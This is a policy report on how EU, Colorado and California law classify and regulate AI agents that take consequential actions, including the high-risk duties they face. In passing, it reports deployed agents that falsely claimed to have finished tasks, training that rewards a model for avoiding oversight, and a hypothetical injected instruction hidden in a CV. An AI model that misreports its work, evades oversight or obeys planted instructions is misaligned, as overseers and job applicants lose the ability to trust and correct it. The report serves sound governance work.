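# Governance standards for AI agents that take consequential actions

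## What an AI agent is and the two ways of classifying it

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using outside tools, with limited human approval along the way. Businesses use agents to process invoices, screen job applicants, issue refunds, write code and repair live computer systems. Lawmakers and regulators can classify agents in two broad ways. They can treat an agent as productivity software, like an email program, in which case the seller owes the ordinary duties of a software seller and the customer is responsible for what it does with the product. Or they can treat it as a critical decision system, which brings special duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight because of what the system decides or does. Statutes use various names for this more heavily regulated class, and the best known is the European Union's "high-risk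 AI system".

### What separates an agent from a chatbot

No legal definition of "agent" exists in the EU's main AI law, the AI Act. People use the word for different kinds of product, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, though the Commission holds that the Act's existing definitions cover agents anyway. Most working definitions share the same parts. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, list five:

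- The system breaks a goal into smaller tasks and puts them in order.
- It calls outside tools, such as a database, a web browser or a payment service.
- It carries out the intermediate steps without a person approving each one.
- It changes something outside itself, for instance by sending an email or altering a record.
- It checks the results and adjusts its plan.

Suppose a customer tells a shop that a parcel arrived broken. A chatbot drafts a reply about the refund policy and leaves the rest to a clerk. An older automation script follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance, such as paying the refund if the order is recent and the customer ticked "damaged". It cannot handle a message that fits no rule. An agent reads the message, finds the order, compares it with the policy, perhaps asks for a photograph, sends the refund through the payment system and updates the customer's file.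 Nobody specified that sequence in advance. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe this as a split between goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, and solution autonomy, which passes to the agent.

When people let an agent choose how to reach a goal, it can go wrong in ways that nobody instructed. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude to run a small office shop at a profit. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

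The legally important difference between a chatbot and an agent is how each causes harm. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that a chatbot often causes harm when a person acts on its output, whereas an agent can cause it directly. The boundary is blurry, though. Their survey of 30 products counted a system as an agent only if it could make at least three tool calls on its own and had permission to change things on a computer. How much a person approves is often a setting, so the same coding agent can run many commands from a single prompt or stop and ask. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves "agentic AI" for systems of several coordinated agents, but many writers use "agentic AI" and "AI agent" interchangeably.

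Agents are also increasingly used to take actions rather than just read data. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts 177,436 publicly available agent tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something. The last group grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, but the paper measures use by downloads, which do not show whether an agent ever called the tool. Most of these tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, but payment tools are growing fast.

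### The supply chain

Several parties stand behind a single action. Suppose that a retailer uses an agent to sort job applications:

- The **model developer** trained the general-purpose model on which the agent runs.
- The **vendor** built the recruitment agent on that model and sells it. The EU AI Act says "provider".
- The **deployer** is the retailer, which puts the agent to use under its own authority.
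- The **user** is the recruiter who gives the agent its instructions.
- The **affected person** is the applicant, who may never learn that the product exists.

One company can hold two of these roles, as when a model developer sells its own coding agent. The market for the underlying models is also concentrated, with nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined running on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

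Each party in this chain knows things the others may not. The model developer knows how its model tends to fail but not how a retailer will use it, while the retailer knows its own hiring process but may not know about those failures. Some risks appear only when the model, the vendor's additions and the deployer's systems are combined, so Reed and colleagues conclude that no single party has a complete picture. Any law that puts all the duties on one party will require it to know or control things it cannot.

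### The two classes and what they cost

| | Productivity software | Critical decision system |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor** | Keep the promises in the contract. Obey general security, consumer and data law. | The same, plus: assess and reduce risks, test the system, document its limits, build in logs and human oversight, and warn customers of important updates. |
| **Deployer** | Answer for the results, as with any other tool. Protect personal data and follow the rules of its own sector. | The same, plus: tell affected people, keep records, assign a trained person who can overrule the system, explain bad outcomes and offer a review. |

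The right-hand column combines requirements from different laws, and few laws impose all of them. Some requirements also apply in the left-hand column. Most types of agent handle names, emails or payment details, so data protection law applies to them nearly everywhere, as Nannini and colleagues note.

The heavier class costs more because it requires tests, documentation and people. Some of these costs rise with every decision. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, when a covered system contributes to a bad outcome for someone, the deployer has 30 days to send that person a plain-language account of the decision and the system's part in it. The deployer must also keep records for at least three years.

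Delay comes mostly from checks before sale. Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, a vendor must complete a conformity assessment, a formal procedure to show that the product meets the legal requirements. Nannini and colleagues argue that some agents cannot currently pass because their behaviour changes after release, through accumulated memory or new tools, in ways that nobody can trace. A vendor that builds for the heavier class today may also find that the rules change before they apply. EU legislators have postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system. Colorado repealed its earlier AI law in May 2026 and replaced it with a narrower one. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company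 xAI delays it.

An agent's class also affects who can be held accountable and by whom. For productivity software, the contract between vendor and deployer settles much of this, but the affected person is not a party to it. Special statutes can give that person rights, though not always the right to sue. For example, only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's new law. In Europe, a deployer that puts an ordinary agent to a high-risk use also takes on the legal duties of a provider.

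### Four tests for drawing the line

Laws and proposals sort agents into the two classes by four tests, often in combination.

A regulator can classify an agent by **the vendor's intended purpose**, which is what the vendor says the product is for in its instructions, contracts, marketing and technical documents. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that summarises internal documents. That agent may carry few duties, but it becomes a different case if someone connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. A vendor can apply this test before selling anything. The test works less well for an agent that can do almost any office task, because the vendor may not know the purpose or may prefer not to write it down. Colorado deals with part of this problem in its exemption for chatbots, which holds only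 if nobody markets, configures or intends the chatbot for consequential decisions (roughly, decisions about a person in areas such as work, credit or housing) and an acceptable-use policy forbids that use.

One test classifies an agent more by the area of life its decisions affect than by its technology. Colorado's statute lists education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. An agent that scores car loan applicants falls within this list, but one that only books appointments at the bank does not, because the statute excludes routine scheduling.

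**How far a human takes part.** California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. For a business to stay outside them, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), a human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Suppose software recommends turning down a prospective tenant. If a manager reads the application and references and is free to disagree, a human has taken part. That is much harder to argue if the manager clicks "confirm" on a hundred rejections in a morning. Colorado sets a lower threshold, under which the output need only be a more than trivial factor that affects the result, so its law could cover the software even when the manager reviews applications carefully. Whichever threshold applies, Reed and colleagues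 see a clear risk that people who nominally decide will slide into rubber-stamping.

The test of **reach and reversibility** concerns what an agent can affect and whether anyone can undo the result. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, contrasts an agent that schedules meetings with one that emails people outside the organisation. A colleague can move a meeting, but nobody can reliably take back an email that a client has read. An organisation can apply this test to each step, for example by letting an agent draft emails freely but stopping it before it sends them.

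The tests can classify the same product differently. Suppose a vendor sells an agent for maintaining a company's servers, and the company lets it delete files without asking. The agent is among the most serious kinds of office software when judged by reach and reversibility, but it is a maintenance tool when judged by intended purpose and subject. Its classification by human participation is unclear, because no human approves the deletions, but deleting files isn't a decision about a person.

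### Decisions about people and actions on the world

Consequential actions are actions by an agent that materially change someone's money, rights, health, safety, data or property, or that are hard to undo. They can be decisions about people, such as refusing a loan, or actions on the world, such as deleting a database. Many laws cover only decisions about people.

Colorado's statute has this gap because its definition covers an action only if it is about a consumer and bears on one of the listed areas. The technology must also process personal data, and the statute excludes activities relating to cybersecurity and system reliability. An agent that wipes a company's order database while trying to fix a fault would almost certainly fall outside the statute. The EU's list has a similar gap. Nannini and colleagues place coding agents under transparency and product-security rules rather than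 in the high-risk class, and an agent that maintains computer systems becomes high-risk mainly when those systems belong to critical infrastructure.

Stein cites agents in real use that have already caused such harms by deleting live databases and exposing hundreds of thousands of patient records. Software development accounts for 67% of the tools in Stein's collection and 90% of the downloads, though public code repositories probably overstate programmers' share of agent use. Even so, laws governing decisions about people seem to miss a large part of what agents currently do.

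The distinction between making a decision about a person and taking an action is not always clear. An agent that stops someone's benefit payments does both in one step. Deleting a clinic's records involves no decision about any patient, but it may leave one without treatment.

### The case for each class

Supporters of the productivity class have some reason to worry about how far a special class would extend. Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that when California drafted its rules on automated decisions, commenters objected that the definition could cover nearly all common business software, including spreadsheets and calculators. Agents are software, and IMDA describes their risks as familiar ones inherited from older programs and language models. Contract, privacy, consumer and security law already apply. The deployer knows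 what the agent is doing in its business, which the vendor of a general-purpose agent often cannot know. If that vendor must build for the most dangerous use it can foresee, a firm that wants help with its meeting notes pays for safeguards meant for hiring. Constant human supervision would also remove much of the reason to use an agent, and IMDA itself calls it impractical at scale.

The productivity class assumes a user who understands the tool and controls it. The case for the critical class starts from the claim that agents weaken both assumptions. Legal responsibility for a machine's failure usually depends on whether someone could have foreseen it, so when an agent does something unforeseeable, the affected person may bear the loss despite never having chosen the product. Deployers cannot easily protect themselves by researching an agent, either. Staufer and colleagues found no public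 information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index, and only four of the 30 agents had agent-specific safety evaluations. Many agents also share the same few models, so one fault can affect thousands of firms at once, however careful each has been. On this view, vendors and model developers need duties before release, because an agent may already have acted by the time a deployer discovers the fault.

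## The EU AI Act: when an agent counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act applies to AI agents but has no category for them. A vendor that wants to know whether its agent is a high-risk AI system has to ask the same questions as the vendor of any other AI product:

1. Is the product an AI system at all? (Article 3(1))
2. Is it a product that EU safety law already regulates, or a safety component of one? (Article 6(1) and Annex I)
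3. Is it for one of the sensitive uses on the Act's list? (Article 6(2) and Annex III)
4. If it is on the list, is its task minor enough for an exception? (Article 6(3))

An agent is high-risk if the answer to the second question is yes, or if the answer to the third is yes and no exception applies. None of the answers depends on how many tools the agent can use or whether anyone can undo its actions.

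The Act states these tests briefly. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains them most fully. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, after the 2 February deadline, as Bollard, King and colleagues note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026). The consultation closed on 23 July. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the privacy software company Secure Privacy, but does not appear to have done so as of early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national regulators to follow them.

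### The definition of an AI system

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with varying levels of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as recommendations or decisions that can influence a physical or virtual environment. An agent that reads a customer's email and changes an order record easily fits this definition. A script that only follows rules a programmer wrote probably doesn't, and the Commission notes that some software for automated decisions falls outside the Act.

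Agents usually run on a general-purpose model, for which the Act has separate rules. The European Commission reasons that an agent is an AI system and not just a model, because it normally also has some kind of interface. Nearly every commercial agent will therefore pass the first test, so its class depends on the other three.

### Agents in regulated products

An AI system is high-risk under the product route if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. That product must also need a third-party conformity assessment before sale. Annex I includes the laws on medical devices, toys, radio equipment and machinery.

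Most office agents have nothing to do with such products, but an agent that controls physical equipment might. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the example of AI that times the doors of a lift. This AI can qualify even if its only purpose is to save time, because a malfunction could injure someone. A smart thermostat does not qualify if the worst it can do is make a room uncomfortable or raise the energy bill.

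*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route in July 2026. AI that a business uses solely for user assistance, efficiency, automation or convenience, with no bearing on safety, now does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that finds repair manuals for a lift technician is therefore probably not high-risk, but one that adjusts the lift's doors probably is.

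The Omnibus also moved machinery to a different part of Annex I, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. Most of the Act's high-risk rules do not apply directly to products in that part. Instead, the sector's own law is supposed to include similar requirements. The maker of an agent that drives a warehouse robot will therefore find its requirements mainly in machinery law.

The Commission's draft, by contrast, reads the product route more broadly. Its test is whether the product faces "enhanced regulatory scrutiny" before sale, which includes some self-checks if the manufacturer must apply official technical standards. Many businesses had assumed that their AI fell outside the product route if the manufacturer could check the product itself, without an outside body. Osborne Clarke expects the Commission's reading to bring in substantially more AI than the plain words of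 the Act suggest. The later Omnibus seems compatible with this reading, since it lets manufacturers whose products contain high-risk AI keep using self-checks where product law allows them.

### The list of sensitive uses

Most business agents that count as high-risk will do so because of Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

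Annex III names specific uses within each of these areas, and the European Commission treats that list as exhaustive, so an agent isn't high-risk just because it works in one of them. Under essential services, for instance, the listed uses are deciding who gets public benefits, judging people's creditworthiness, assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance, and sorting emergency calls.

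In employment, whether an agent is high-risk can depend on whom it works for. An agent that ranks applicants for a recruiter is high-risk, but one that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker is not, because the jobseeker controls it and uses it outside the employer's selection process. An agent that answers new employees' questions about company policy is also outside the recruitment category, though it could fall under another part of the high-risk list if it feeds into their performance reviews.

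Annex III can also cover ordinary office work, because it includes decisions that affect the terms of someone's work. The Commission counts refusing a leave request or significantly changing someone's regular hours, but not allocating office space or setting lunch breaks within a shift. It also counts cases in which a manager formally makes the decision but relies significantly on the system's output. An agent that manages staff calendars could therefore be high-risk even if its vendor never thought of it as HR software.

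Some of the high-risk uses cover only judgements about people. For example, scoring an individual's creditworthiness is high-risk, but scoring a company from its balance sheet is not, even if its staff depend on the loan.

Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, as Article 3(12) defines that term. The vendor must assess this before it sells the agent, so an agent can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

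### The exceptions for minor tasks

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk class if it meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3). The common idea is that the system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Commission's draft gives examples of each:

| Condition | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow procedural task** | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" to the person deciding |
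| **Improving finished human work** | Flagging contradictions in a completed report | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| **Detecting patterns in past decisions** | Auditing old hiring decisions with anonymised data | Inferring criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| **Preparatory task** | Finding the legal provisions that apply to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide that claim |

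The European Commission wants vendors to read these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. But a vendor that meets one of them doesn't have to show separately that its product is safe, and the exemption holds even if some risks remain.

An agent will often fail the conditions because it does too much of the job. Software that only turns CVs into a searchable database meets them. An agent that also suggests whom to interview, as buyers usually want, does not, even though most of its work is still clerical.

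A system on the list cannot qualify for an exception if it profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, finances, health, reliability or behaviour. Using people's records to predict how well they would do a job is profiling, but sorting them by age or height may not be.

A system that profiles people cannot use the exceptions, even if the people profiled are not the ones the decision is about. The Commission gives the example of a system that checks whether recruiters depart from company hiring patterns. It might qualify for the third exception, but it stays high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Osborne Clarke thinks AI systems for recruitment, credit assessment, migration and law enforcement usually involve some profiling, so the exceptions would be of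 little use in the areas where vendors would most like to rely on them.

Vendors judge for themselves whether an exception applies. They must document their reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database, though the Omnibus has simplified registration. Regulators can review the assessment and fine a vendor that misclassified its product to avoid the rules. Customers may be a more immediate check, since Osborne Clarke expects them not to buy a system if they disagree with the vendor's classification.

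### General-purpose agents and paragraph 12

The Commission addresses agents that can do almost any office task in paragraph 12 of the draft's general principles.

If a vendor presents its system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses, paragraph 12 treats the vendor as intending those uses too, which makes the system high-risk. The European Commission says this applies particularly if the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

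Suppose three companies sell the same agent:

- The first advertises it as a colleague for any office job and says nothing about hiring, credit or the other listed uses. Its agent is high-risk.
- The second uses the same advertising but bans high-risk uses in its terms of service. Its demonstration video shows the agent shortlisting applicants. Its agent is also high-risk, because a disclaimer doesn't help if the vendor's examples or product positioning promote the use it forbids.
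- The third advertises specific tasks such as scheduling and expense reports. Its instructions, contracts and marketing all clearly rule out the listed uses. Its agent is not high-risk.

Read literally, paragraph 12 would make a very large number of general-purpose agents high-risk, because "it can do anything" is a natural way to advertise one. But vendors can avoid that result by stating limits that are clear, concrete and consistent across all their materials. They don't have to build an agent that refuses to rank applicants, so the third company's software could be identical to the first's.

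The legal basis of paragraph 12 is also open to challenge. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose by what the vendor specifies, and the Act treats reasonably foreseeable misuse as outside that purpose. Paragraph 12 treats a vendor's silence about a use as intent, partly because the use is foreseeable. A vendor could argue in court that this confuses intended purpose with foreseeable misuse. The Commission could answer that "any office job" is itself a statement of purpose, and that hiring is an office job.

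Elsewhere in the draft, a system's capability alone doesn't make it high-risk. For example, a system for comparing tender offers isn't high-risk just because it could in theory evaluate a bid from a self-employed person.

If vendors respond by excluding high-risk uses, Article 25 will shift much of the responsibility to customers who use an ordinary agent for a high-risk purpose. That may be fair to a vendor that really did not want its agent used to rank job applicants, but it helps the applicants less, because the business now responsible did not build the agent.

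### Why a human reviewer does not change the class

In the European Commission's view, whether a system is high-risk depends on whether its intended purpose includes a listed use, and a human reviewer does not change that purpose. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be strange if adding that oversight removed a system from the class. California's privacy rules, by contrast, do not apply if a human reviewer plays a real enough part in a decision.

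Under Article 6(3), the reviewer's role may still help the vendor show that the system's own task is only procedural or preparatory. But a vendor cannot qualify for an exception simply by requiring a person to approve the output. One of the Commission's examples is a system that sorts job applicants into low, medium and high risk after a background check. A person formally reviews the files, but employers may give "high risk" applicants lower priority or exclude them before anyone has looked at their files.

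The main drawback of the Commission's rule is that designing good human review into a tool doesn't change its classification. A tool that makes a recruiter read the whole application before seeing a score is in the same class as one that rejects people automatically. But a vendor classifies its product before selling it, when it can't know whether a customer's staff will read the files or click through them, and the rule doesn't require the vendor to guess.

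### Agents that work together

A vendor might try to avoid a high-risk classification by dividing a job among several agents. For example, one agent might copy work histories from CVs into a table, a second compare each row with the job description, and a third email invitations to the best matches. The first and third could look like narrow procedural tools if a regulator examined each agent separately.

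The Commission would assess all three as one system because their joint outputs materially influence a decision about each applicant. The draft explicitly applies this to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A component that would qualify for an exception on its own loses that exception when it is part of such a system. A function stays outside the system only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the decision.

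This works best when one vendor designs the whole arrangement. It is harder to apply when a customer connects agents from several vendors, or when an agent chooses its own tools as it runs, because the result may be a combination that no vendor intended.

### An office assistant, step by step

Suppose a vendor sells an office assistant agent to retailers. At first it only schedules staff meetings, and all the vendor's materials describe it that way. The assistant is an AI system, but it is not high-risk because it isn't part of a regulated product and scheduling staff meetings is not on the Annex III list. The vendor therefore doesn't need an exception.

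If the vendor starts marketing the assistant for scheduling job interviews, it is still not high-risk, but for a different reason. The European Commission treats interview scheduling as part of recruitment but exempts it as a narrow procedural task. Its example is software that matches calendars, sends reminders and records requests for a sign language interpreter. The vendor must now document its assessment and register the product, even though the assistant does almost the same thing as before.

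Next, the vendor adds a feature that ranks CVs and suggests the five best applicants. This feature is high-risk because evaluating candidates is a listed use, and the draft gives a "top 5" list as an example. The exceptions for narrow or preparatory tasks don't apply, since the ranking directly affects whom the retailer interviews. The feature also profiles applicants by evaluating them from their personal data, which would rule out an exception anyway. It is high-risk even though a recruiter can ignore the ranking.

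The new feature can also end the old one's exemption. If the assistant picks five applicants and books their interviews in a single run, the scheduling is part of a high-risk system. The vendor could keep a separate scheduling product outside the high-risk class, but only if it works independently of the selection feature. That would be difficult to show for one agent with a shared memory.

Finally, the vendor lets the assistant issue refunds to the retailer's customers. Annex III has no entry for refunds, so an agent that did only this would not be high-risk, even if it paid out thousands of euros a day without anyone's approval. It could become high-risk if it also judged whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, or if it decided claims for public benefits for a government office.

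The whole assistant is still high-risk because one of its intended uses, CV ranking, is on the Act's list. The refund feature is part of a high-risk system only because the vendor bundled it with CV ranking. If the vendor sold it as a genuinely separate agent, that agent would not be high-risk, although its mistakes would cost the retailer and its customers just as much.

### Harmful actions outside the list

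The Act's list of high-risk uses is built around decisions about people, so it misses other consequential actions, such as the refund agent's. An agent that deletes a retailer's order database or pays a false invoice also falls outside the list. The list does include critical infrastructure, but according to Osborne Clarke, that entry covers only safety components, and only when the deployer is a critical entity under a separate EU directive.

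The Act's definition of a safety component takes account of damage to property, but it doesn't make the retailer's database agent high-risk, because the agent is not part of a product under Annex I.

Some judgements about people also fall outside the list because of who makes them. The Commission gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering. The firm is meeting its own legal obligations and not acting for the police, so the system does not count as high-risk under the law enforcement category, even though it can still wrongly flag a client.

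A closed list is useful because a vendor can usually check it before sale without predicting everything that might go wrong, and the same answer applies in every EU country. The European Commission also argues that the list spares most AI systems in the eight areas from unnecessary burdens. A test based on whether an agent could cause serious harm would cover far more products, including almost any agent with permission to delete files or spend money.

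Some of the Act's rules also apply to agents outside the list. The Act bans some forms of manipulation by agents of any class, and since August 2026 its transparency rules have applied to agents that interact with people. These rules do little about a deleted database, so the retailer would have to rely mainly on the ordinary law for software.

The European Commission can add uses to Annex III, within limits set by the Act, and must review the list every year. This power would work well for a new kind of decision about people, such as a form of scoring not foreseen in 2024. It would work less well for an agent that is dangerous because of its permissions, since such an agent could wipe a database whether it is used in a shop, a school or a law firm. The Commission says its thinking on agents is preliminary, and has invited bids for technical work on evaluating their safety and security.

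## The EU AI Act: what high-risk status requires, and whether agents can meet it

The retailer's office assistant became a high-risk system when its vendor added CV ranking. The vendor will have to show that the product meets a set of legal requirements, and the retailer will have to supervise it in use. EU legislators have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list of high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. But vendors are already designing the agents they will sell then, and several of the duties are a poor fit for software that chooses its own steps.

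### What the vendor must do

Articles 9 to 15 cover the product itself. Articles 16 and 17 make the vendor responsible for it and for the procedures behind it.

| Duty | What it means for an agent that ranks applicants |
|---|---|
| **Risk management** (Article 9) | Look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the agent's life, including risks from how much it does alone. |
| **Data** (Article 10) | Check training and test data for gaps and bias, which is hard if another company trained the model. |
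| **Technical documentation** (Article 11) | Describe the system well enough for a regulator to judge it. For an agent, that should include its tools, memory and permissions. |
| **Logging** (Article 12) | Record events automatically, so that someone can later reconstruct why an applicant came last. |
| **Instructions** (Article 13) | Tell the retailer what the agent can and cannot do, and how its performance varies between groups of people. |
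| **Human oversight** (Article 14) | Let a person understand, overrule and stop the agent while it works. |
| **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity** (Article 15) | Declare how accurate the agent is, and make it withstand errors and attacks. |
| **Quality management** (Article 17) | Keep written procedures for designing, testing and correcting the agent. |

Before selling the agent, the vendor must complete a conformity assessment (Article 43) and register the product in an EU database (Article 49). For most uses on the Act's list, including hiring, the vendor assesses its own product. Only biometric systems on the list may need an outside body to assess them. Regulators don't approve the agent in advance, but they can later demand its documents, test it and order it off the market.

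After the sale, the vendor must monitor how the agent performs (Article 72) and report serious incidents (Article 73). The reporting duty depends on a causal link between the system and the harm, which Gardhouse and colleagues expect to be hard to establish for agents. If the assistant wrongly rejects a whole group of applicants, the fault may lie in the model, a search tool, the retailer's settings or a combination of these.

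### What the deployer must do

The retailer has fewer duties. The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires it to take technical and organisational measures to follow the vendor's instructions, and to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The article also requires the retailer to monitor the agent, suspend its use if it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. A rejected applicant can ask the retailer to explain the agent's role in the decision.

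These duties are light given how much the deployer controls. The retailer decides which mailboxes and databases the agent can reach and which steps need approval, and those choices can matter as much as anything in the vendor's design. Gardhouse and colleagues find the light duties concerning, and they also argue that the Act does not require deployers to put the vendor's oversight measures into practice. That seems to go too far, because a vendor can write those measures into the instructions, which the deployer must follow. The strength of the retailer's duty therefore depends on the instructions it receives.

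Article 27 also requires an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, mainly from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A benefits office has to do one, but a private retailer that uses an agent to hire shop staff doesn't. The assessment is done once or periodically, and the agent may behave differently a few months later.

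### Accuracy when a task has no right answer

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the vendor must declare in the instructions. The requirement suits software that recognises images, because a tester can compare its answers with the correct labels. But many of the tasks people give agents have no correct answer. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities.

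Anthropic's 2025 trials, in which Claude ran an office vending machine, illustrate the problem, although a snack shop is not on the Act's high-risk list. Claude did parts of the job well, such as noticing that staff wanted specialty drinks, finding suppliers and adjusting its stock. But it let employees talk it into discounts, once offered to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and had lost money by the end of the month.

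For the second round, Anthropic used better models and added another agent as "CEO". This system did better in Anthropic's offices but still failed at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it also ordered live fish for the machine. The newspaper reported a loss of hundreds of dollars in its headline, less than the figure Gardhouse and colleagues give.

A vendor could report this agent's monthly profit, but it would struggle to declare an accuracy figure because nobody can mark each discount as right or wrong. A good score at Anthropic's offices would also have given the newspaper little evidence of how the agent would do with different customers.

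Robustness, the second requirement in Article 15, is more relevant to what went wrong. It concerns whether a system keeps working properly when conditions change, including when people interact with it. The Act's examples of how to achieve this are backups and fail-safe plans. Those help when a component breaks, but none had broken when employees talked Claude into discounts.

A partial solution is to test for clear mistakes. A tester can check whether changing a name changes the hiring agent's ranking, or whether the agent emailed the wrong person, even though nobody can prove that it put the best applicant first. A vendor could run such tests many times and publish the failure rates. However, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, the relevant standard offers metrics and methods but sets no threshold for how accurate a system must be before it can be sold.

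### Limits on permissions

Nannini and colleagues argue that a vendor's standing instruction telling an agent not to delete files isn't a security control, because the model may fail to follow it or an attacker may trick the model into deleting files. They read Article 15's cybersecurity requirement as demanding limits outside the model. An agent that summarises emails, for example, should have read-only access to the inbox, so that it cannot send or delete anything, whatever its instructions are.

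The same approach would let the hiring agent read applications and write scores into one field of the retailer's database, with no access to payroll. The vendor could also issue credentials for one action at a time, so that the agent doesn't have permanent access to several systems.

Restricting an agent's permissions is probably the easiest of the hard requirements to meet, since engineers already do this for ordinary software. It limits the damage an agent can do but doesn't make the agent trustworthy. For example, a job applicant could hide an instruction in a CV to rank it first. If the agent followed it, the agent would do harm using only the permissions it needs for its job. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey of attacks on agents which found that current defences don't prevent this kind of misuse or stop an attack on one tool from spreading to others.

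### Logging across many tools

The hiring agent might use a recruitment database, a calendar and an email service, each with its own records. To explain a rejection, the vendor and retailer need a single log of what the agent read, which tool it called, what permission it used and what happened next. The log should also distinguish the agent's actions from those of the recruiter whose account it uses.

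The log has to come from the tools as well as from the agent, because the agent's own account of its work can be wrong. Nannini and colleagues describe tests on deployed agents in which some reported finishing a task while the state of the system showed otherwise.

They would also record every request for human approval, who received it, what that person decided and why. They reason that Article 14 requires effective oversight during use, and that a vendor cannot prove this with a design document alone. This is a demanding reading of the Act, and it would produce a lot of records for an agent that takes thousands of steps a day.

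### Human oversight of long action chains

Article 14 requires, as far as appropriate and proportionate, that a person can monitor the system, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it in a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues call the assumptions behind this requirement naive. An agent may act faster than anyone can follow. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has predicted what should trigger it, and a rollback needs a safe state to return to. If the recruiter stops the hiring agent halfway through sending 400 rejection emails, 200 people will already have received one.

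Nannini and colleagues are more optimistic. They distinguish between reviewing actions afterwards, intervening while the agent works, and monitoring the system continuously. Reviewing afterwards is enough for some tasks, but not for irreversible actions whose remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is unacceptable. The agent should ask for approval before taking those actions, and the deployer should be able to adjust which actions need approval.

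They also suggest that the system pause only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval, so that the rest of the work can continue. The hiring agent could keep booking interviews while a recruiter reviews the rejections. This would help only if the recruiter examines the rejections properly.

Training can reward a model for avoiding oversight, so a vendor needs controls that the agent cannot get around, not just instructions to cooperate. The human overseer may also take the blame for failures that nobody in that position could have prevented. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis that calls such a person a "liability sponge".

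### Behavioural drift and "substantial modification"

A conformity assessment describes a product at one point in time. If the product later undergoes a "substantial modification", it needs a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the vendor did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues apply the definition to three kinds of change:

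- **Planned adaptation.** The agent picks from a documented set of tools, or uses information from earlier in the same session. This is not a substantial modification if the vendor foresaw, tested and documented it.
- **Continued learning.** The agent's underlying model keeps training on data from its use. This may be a substantial modification if the original assessment didn't cover it.
- **Emergent drift.** The agent finds new ways to combine its tools, or builds up memories that gradually change how it works. This is the hardest case.

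Suppose the hiring agent stores in its memory that one recruiter usually rejects candidates with career gaps, and starts ranking such candidates lower for every recruiter. The product has changed, although neither the vendor nor the retailer has updated anything. The change may have no specific date, and the vendor may not know about it.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. If a vendor can't tell whether its agent still behaves as it did in the assessment, it can't show that the agent is still accurate, robust or under effective oversight. At minimum, they propose saving versions of the agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals, comparing its behaviour with the original baseline, and reassessing it when the difference passes a threshold.

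This finding applies only to drift that nobody can trace. A vendor can avoid much of that drift by switching off long-term memory, keeping the list of tools fixed and staying on one version of the model. The agent would be less useful, but the vendor could assess it. Systems of several interacting agents are harder to assess because researchers have not yet developed mature ways to evaluate them.

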